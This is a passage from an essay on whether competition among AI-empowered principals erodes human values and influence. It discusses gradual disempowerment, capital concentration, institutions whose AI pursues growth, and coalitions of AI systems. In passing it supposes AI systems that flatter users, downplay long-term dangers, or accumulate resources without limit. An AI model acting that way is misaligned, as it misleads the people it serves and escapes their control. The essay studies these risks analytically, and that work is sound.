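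P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

where each probability assumes that the conditions before it have also failed. Assadi didn't give numbers of his own. Someone who thought each condition as likely to fail as not would have to put the chance of an evolutionary future at 12.5 per cent or more, leaving aside the chance that humanity dies out first. To get the bound below 1 per cent with three equal probabilities, she would need to put each of them below about 22 per cent. This takes quite a lot of confidence, given that no world government has ever existed.

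A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants, and then everyone could spend more freely. Bostrom also favoured a single authority at the highest level, which might be anything from a democratic world government to a widely shared, self-enforcing moral code. He suggested that it could subsidise eudaemonic agents and tax their rivals. A single country that tried this would fall behind the others. The authority would also have to last, and Assadi pointed out that even a world government that survived for a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time Earth can support life.

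Coordination without a government has worked on a small scale. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered places, drew lots for them and moved along by one place each day. They watched one another, so they needed no outside authority. States might also manage without one by depositing large sums that they would lose if they broke a treaty, or by jointly building machines to enforce it. But one rival might hide a trick in a machine that both had built. In a programming contest in 2015, entrants had to write deceptive software for nuclear inspections that looked honest. The winning program could wrongly identify an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead, which would have let a country take credit for dismantling a weapon that it had kept.

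Hanson (2008) likewise thought that the character of our descendants would depend on how strongly they coordinated during a crucial period. But a voluntary agreement doesn't work against locusts, so the other parties would together have to be strong enough to force them to comply.

A lasting advantage for defenders would let each principal stop competing without anyone's permission. Assadi gives the historical example of the Andaman Islanders, who went on hunting and gathering for thousands of years while farmers took over the mainland. They didn't need to compete because nobody had ships good enough to reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will isolate groups of galaxies in the same way. Principals could compete as hard as anyone until they were safe and then turn to what they really cared about, as Shulman's Eudaimonians do. Assadi wasn't sure that people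 would give up so much now for something so far away.

An accumulator also has to recognise when she is safe, and still want to stop accumulating. Bostrom feared that some eudaemonic agents would survive only by suppressing their inclinations for ever. A foundation that has spent a century hiring and promoting people because they are good at making money may have nobody left who wants to give it away. Its managers can always point to a rival that is still growing, and they may be right that the rival is dangerous.

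## What changes when every principal has obedient AI

An obedient AI would not help managers who can't bring themselves to stop accumulating, because it would make them more money. Kulveit and colleagues fear something similar for whole societies. In what they call "gradual disempowerment", people lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, even while each AI system follows its instructions.

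The argument begins with how much firms and governments need people today. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60 per cent of GDP, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This gives both a reason to treat people fairly well even when nobody votes or goes on strike, but that reason weakens if AI does the work.

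Kulveit and colleagues don't sort their mechanisms by patience, measurability and consumption, but it is possible to do so.

| Mechanism | Property it depends on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People lose their wages | Consumption | They have to pay for food and housing out of savings |
| Firms hand decisions to AI to keep up with rivals | None | Better decisions help patient firms and firms with vague goals too |
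| People stop learning skills that AI will soon replace | None | Those who look further ahead have at least as much reason to stop |
| AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy | Consumption | A business earns back what it pays for land, but a family doesn't |
| AI-made media and companions compete for attention | Measurability | Developers can count hours of use more easily than benefits to the user |
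| States stop depending on citizens' taxes | Consumption | Schools no longer pay for themselves |
| AI replaces soldiers and police who could refuse orders | None | Rulers escape a check on their power, whatever they want to do with it |
| Firms and states race for profit and strength | Rarely impatience | Patient rivals race too if losing could eliminate them |

Impatience matters surprisingly little here. Kulveit and colleagues write about short-term incentives, but their examples include AI companies that resist regulation for the sake of future profits and states that compete for strategic advantage. Patient principals want future profits and strategic advantage at least as much as impatient ones do, as in the contest with a weekly deadline.

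The effect on states mostly concerns consumption. A government that cares nothing for its citizens will still pay for schools if educated workers bring in more tax than the schools cost. Once AI brings in the tax instead, spending on schools is only consumption. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention.

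### Who owns the machines

People who lost their wages could keep their influence if they owned the AI. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, pointed out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. The owners needn't understand the new economy, because AI can invest for them, much as venture capitalists invest for their clients today. He didn't see why competition would push anyone to give an AI its own money, since an owner could tell her AI to make her as much money as possible and never check on it. If AI systems did earn good wages, states could tax them at more than 50 per cent.

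Davidson expected power to end up in few hands. But he thought a future in which everybody lost influence even though alignment had been solved was about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Living costs help explain why the owners might be few. Suppose a baker has £500,000 in savings that earn 5 per cent a year, and spends £50,000 a year on living. While her wage covers this, her savings grow at the full 5 per cent. If AI takes her job, she has to draw the £50,000 from her savings, which earn only half that at first, and they run out in about 14 years. A neighbour with £50 million, who is no more patient than she is and wants the same things, also spends £50,000 a year, but this is only a thousandth of his wealth, which keeps growing at almost 5 per cent even if he has no wage.

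Faster growth could keep her from running out of money. If automation raised the return to 30 per cent, her savings would bring in £150,000 a year and she could reinvest two-thirds of it. But anyone with the same living costs and less than about £167,000 would still run out, and many people have no savings.

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a longer analysis of this world, at the end of 2025. They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality keeps growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. Hammers become less valuable when there aren't enough hands to use them, so as the rich accumulated capital, their returns fell and wages rose. Robots that can work without people would remove this correction, and a family that spent its fortune could never earn it back.

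They conclude that the earth would go to those who start out richest, who are the most patient "or act that way by saving a lot", who take the right amount of risk, and who can commit themselves and their heirs to this behavior. The quoted phrase also covers impatient people who save only because they love being rich.

The condition about risk is separate from patience, measurability and consumption, because a principal with perfect patience and no expenses could still lose everything by taking too much risk. Suppose an investment doubles in half of all years and loses 60 per cent in the other half. It gains 20 per cent a year on average, but a good year and a bad year together turn £100 into £80, so a principal who puts everything into it will typically lose about 11 per cent a year. If she keeps a third of her wealth in it and the rest in cash, a good year and a bad year turn £100 into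 about £107, and she typically gains about 3 per cent a year. The Kelly rule, a formula for maximising long-run growth, gives a third as the best fraction here.

Ownership is already very unequal. By Trammell and Patel's figures, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and the richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of household-held public stock, while the poorer half own 1 per cent. The share of American corporate capital in private firms has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent, and small investors mostly can't buy into these firms.

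In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) doubts that wages' share of income would fall to zero. He argues that this would require either machines that replace people perfectly in every task or a return on capital that stays permanently above what savers demand, however much capital accumulates. Rapid progress also makes last year's machines obsolete, which lowers the return on owning them. He considers it quite possible that capital's share would rise to 60 or 70 per cent and stop there.

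Whether the baker's own wage covers her bills matters more to her than what share of national income goes to wages. If it does, she can leave her savings alone and they will grow as fast as anyone's. Trammell and Patel later added that wages might be very high in their scenario, because people could keep working even though nobody needed them to. In that case, a splurge would be easier to recover from than they suggest.

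Another objection is that owners might fail to move their capital into the new economy. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compared people who own capital today with the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled the government, yet within a century or two they had lost their dominance to industrialists, many of whom had started with a small loan. The aristocrats could have sold land and invested broadly in new industries, but much of the growth came from firms that outsiders couldn't identify or invest in at the start.

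Even small losses of this kind add up. If established owners lose 1 per cent of their share to newcomers in each round of growth, they have half their original share after 69 rounds. Millidge thought they probably lost more than half in each round. If they lost exactly half, they would have under 1 per cent of their original share after seven rounds. Faster growth would make the rounds shorter.

His argument is weaker if AI is obedient. He assumed independent AI agents that build up their own capital, but an obedient AI that founded a brilliant company would do so for its principal. The aristocrats lost their position to other people, and owners in an automated economy might lose theirs the same way. Trammell and Patel expect even this turnover to fade, because the founders of new firms will be machines that people own and can leave to their children.

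### Institutions as principals

Jan Kulveit, who led the work on gradual disempowerment with Raymond Douglas, replied to Davidson in comments on Davidson's notes. He expected an institution's AI to serve the institution's interests rather than those of the people nominally in charge. In his view, the head of a state or a large company is often "more a servant of the entity" than its principal. His example was Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which traces its origins to the customs collectors of the thirteenth century. Kings once had a real say in what the collectors took and could spend the proceeds. The authority still collects in the King's name, but he no longer has that say.

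Another commenter thought this a poor example of power slipping away quietly, because Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave up their remaining powers after seeing what had happened in France. That is a good objection in the case of kings, but Thellusson's heirs lost much of their money to trustees and lawyers without any bloodshed, and there too the institution kept running in the name of the people it was failing.

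An institution can also have a goal that none of its members holds. Suppose a fund is run by three trustees who all joined to give money away. One wants to spend the money on schools, one on parks and one on a hospital. Each would rather keep it invested for another year than spend it on either of the other causes. Every proposal to spend therefore loses two to one, and the fund reinvests everything, just like the endowment that aims to be the largest in the world.

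If the trustees now told an obedient AI to serve the fund, it would have to infer the fund's goal from the minutes. It would learn that the fund's decisions had always favored growth, and so it would adopt an easily measured goal that leads it to accumulate resources forever. The trustees could prevent this by agreeing to split the money three ways. But they might put off the agreement each year, and the AI might be choosing their successors by the time they wanted it.

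A person with obedient AI can tell it to stop accumulating resources, but when the principal is an institution, everyone who works there may want to stop and still lack the authority to give that order. Kulveit described this as a dilemma for the American government. If its AI serves the state as a whole, officials may end up approving decisions that no person really controls. If it serves the president, the country becomes a personal dictatorship, which other officials and citizens would resist.

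Obedient AI could also make institutions spend less on people. A company that replaces its employees with AI still has to buy electricity and computers, but it no longer has to pay anyone enough to raise a family or support a church. Unless its shareholders insist on larger dividends, it can reinvest the difference. Replacing employees therefore lowers the company's c in the growth equation, even if nobody there becomes greedier.

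Davidson asked why the people in office wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its citizens. The first question is hard to answer for a company with one dominant owner, who can order the change herself. It is easier to answer for a democracy, which divides authority so that no one person can redirect the whole government. Protecting citizens is only one of a state's formal goals, and it is harder to measure than revenue or military strength.

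Citizens might still be able to force an institution to serve them. Trammell and Patel suggest that citizens could keep real power after their work lost its value, because power can also come from the ability to destroy, and AI may make biological weapons easier to build. A critic who had worked on the disempowerment paper replied in the comments that such weapons threaten people far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. A state that feared attacks by its citizens might also prefer a smaller population.

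### Better advice and longer plans

Capable AI could remove several of the obstacles that have kept patient principals from winning. Hanson's planners could retire before anyone discovered their mistakes, but an obedient AI can still be running in fifty years to correct the mistakes it made. If this raised the return on long projects, patient people would gain the most, because they own more of those projects.

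Investment advice might also become more equal. Trammell and Patel expect that, in the long run, everyone who spends the same amount on AI advisers will get equally good advice. The rich could still afford more, but people with similar fortunes would no longer differ in investment skill, only in how much they saved and how much risk they took. Competition would then favour patience more reliably than it did in Franklin's day.

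A patient person's heirs may still be less patient and spend what they inherit. Trammell and Patel expect people to put more of their wealth into trusts that limit what heirs can spend, and they note that it may be much easier to commit an AI to a policy than a person. They also expect foundations that spend slowly to grow in importance. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5 per cent of their assets each year, but this would hardly slow their growth if returns were many times higher.

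Such a trust needs an AI that will disobey the heir. If a patient founder leaves her fortune to a son who spends freely, an AI that obeys him will help him spend it. An AI that refuses him obeys only the founder, who is dead and can't explain what she meant when circumstances change. Franklin's managers also had no founder to ask when apprenticeships died out, but they could at least use their own judgement.

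People may not want good advice, either. Davidson tried to build the best case for gradual disempowerment assuming the alignment problem is solved. In his story, people come to prefer AI that flatters them and their political side, so companies stop offering AI that tells unwelcome truths. In a broader version, people also become "short termist" and say they don't care what happens in twenty years. A few truth-seekers could keep their share of wealth by copying everyone else's investments, but that share might be less than 1 per cent of the world's total. They could also be outvoted on how to use everything beyond Earth, and copying investments wouldn't prevent that.

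Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, though still not very likely. In his story, impatience spreads because it gives people an excuse for what they are already doing, not through competition between patient and impatient savers. The growth equation can't represent this because it treats people's preferences as fixed.

### Easier checking

Obedient AI would solve the baker's problem with the assistant who neglected the neighbours. The baker could tell the AI to spend half its time on the neighbours, and it would do so without a bonus. Much of the disadvantage that Holmstrom and Milgrom described comes from having to use pay to motivate people who want something else.

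She would still need to know whether the AI was any good at making a street friendlier. An AI evaluator might talk to every neighbour, compare the street with a thousand others and predict which changes would last. This would cost much less than a team of sociologists, and it would narrow the gap between her goal and her rival's. Some gap would remain if the evaluator had itself learned from results that people could check quickly. In one of Davidson's more pessimistic scenarios, AI systems become very reliable on questions that people can verify while playing down dangers further in the future. He thought it more likely that honesty on verifiable questions would extend to questions about those dangers.

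People's own influence may be among the hardest things to check. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which GDP rises, technology advances and people live better than before, while AI systems make a growing share of the decisions. The usual statistics would not show that people had lost influence. They propose new measures, such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. None of these quite measures influence. If an owner let her AI run everything, the measure of corporate decisions would suggest that she had lost influence, even if the AI did exactly what she wanted and she could overrule it at any time.

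### The bill for supporting people

Neither better plans nor better checking would remove the cost of supporting people, but automation changes how much of a disadvantage that cost is.

At a return of 5 per cent, the fund that spends £2 million a year on a fixed number of people has to set aside £40 million of its £100 million to cover that spending. At 30 per cent, it has to set aside less than £7 million, and the other £93 million can grow as fast as its rival's money. Higher returns therefore make it easier to keep people comfortable, provided prices stay at today's level.

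Prices may not stay where they are, though. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI-run businesses could bid up the cost of land, energy and raw materials until people couldn't afford necessities. If the fund's yearly bill starts at F and rises at a rate g, while its investments earn r, the sum it has to set aside is

F ÷ (r − g)

| Return | Yearly rise in the bill | Sum to set aside |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | £40 million |
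| 30% | 0% | £6.7 million |
| 30% | 20% | £20 million |
| 30% | 28% | £100 million |

In the last row, the whole fund goes to support, leaving nothing to grow. If the bill rises as fast as the investments, no sum is large enough. The fund could buy land early to protect itself, but letting people live there would mean giving up a rising rent.

Trammell and Patel give some reason to think the danger would come late. Natural resources such as land and minerals currently earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income, and this share may stay low for a long time. They expect it to rise towards 100 per cent only when technology approaches its limits and robot factories and solar panels fill the world. People might therefore be cheap to support for decades, but they would need to keep enough wealth through that period to pay for their support once it became expensive.

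A fund that spends a fixed fraction of its wealth also does better than before by one measure. If it spends 2 per cent a year and both funds earn 30 per cent, it has 72 per cent as much as its rival when the rival has grown 148-fold, compared with 14 per cent when both earn 5 per cent. But the rival now takes 17 years to grow that much instead of a century, and the fund loses just as much ground in any given number of years at either return. Faster growth therefore helps the fund only if the competition ends when resources run out, and not on a fixed date.

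Davidson proposed that the state give everyone some money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the interest. This would give people a lasting income without yearly redistribution. But people who spent all the interest would lose influence, because their wealth would stay the same while those who reinvested grew richer. At a return of 5 per cent, after a century they would have less than a hundredth as much as someone who started with the same amount and reinvested everything. To keep their share of total wealth, they would have to spend no larger a fraction of their wealth than others did.

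The opposite rule would address this more directly. Trammell and Patel consider requiring everyone to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth, as American foundations already must, so that heavy savers couldn't outgrow the rest. If the minimum were 2 per cent, the supporting fund would keep up with a rival with no interest in supporting anybody. They admit this amounts to a clumsy tax of 100 per cent on saving above some level.

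Such a rule would have to cover almost every country. Investors can shift new investment abroad even when they can't move existing factories, and high returns let them do it quickly. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal holdings in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. If she puts all her new investment in the other, she will have twice as much capital there after about ten years at a return of 5 per cent, or after one year at a return of 100 per cent. The low-tax country could then outgrow the others and become strong enough to ignore their complaints.

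### Whether competition can preserve values

In a talk he posted in January 2026, Beren Millidge questioned whether fierce competition destroys everything except the pursuit of power. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that offers few places to specialise, yet no single species has replaced all the others. Under what biologists call frequency-dependent selection, a species' advantage shrinks as it becomes common, because others gain by evolving ways to exploit or resist it.

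Human values also came out of competition. Affection helped our ancestors find partners, curiosity helped them learn, and anger at cheats helped them protect cooperative groups, which could defeat individuals who didn't cooperate. Millidge therefore expected that a world of many competing AI systems might develop its own versions of friendship, fairness and tolerance. He also thought these systems would band together against an agent that wanted only paperclips. Such a coalition might be able to restrain the locust-like agents in Carlsmith's talk.

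His conditions for this were roughly equal power among the competitors, gains from trade, some memory of how others have behaved, and limited ability to calculate. People follow rules such as "thou shalt not steal" partly because they can't calculate exactly when stealing would benefit them. An AI that could calculate this every time might cooperate for as long as it was useful and have nothing we would call values.

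In his account, AI systems that last for centuries have more reason to protect their reputations, since they will keep meeting the same partners. But an immortal AI with a single goal, such as making staples, has less to trade than a person who wants many different things at different times.

One reader objected that cooperation among machines needn't include people. Corporations have reputations, keep agreements and form alliances, which the reader granted is useful to us, but a world of only corporations would, in this reader's view, be dead. Another reader distinguished friendship from cooperation that lasts only while it benefits both sides, and cared only about whether friendship survives. Millidge agreed in the discussion that competition doesn't always produce goodness, and that the cooperation he expected might leave humans out.

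His own conditions support the same conclusion, because people whose work has no value and who own nothing don't have roughly equal power and have little to trade. A coalition of AI systems would have a competitive reason to look after its useful members, like an owner who spends on her workers' health, but no such reason to look after anyone else. Obedient AI systems might still protect people if their principals told them to. Whether principals gave those instructions would depend on who still owned enough to be a principal, and on whether that owner was a person or a company that no longer employed people.
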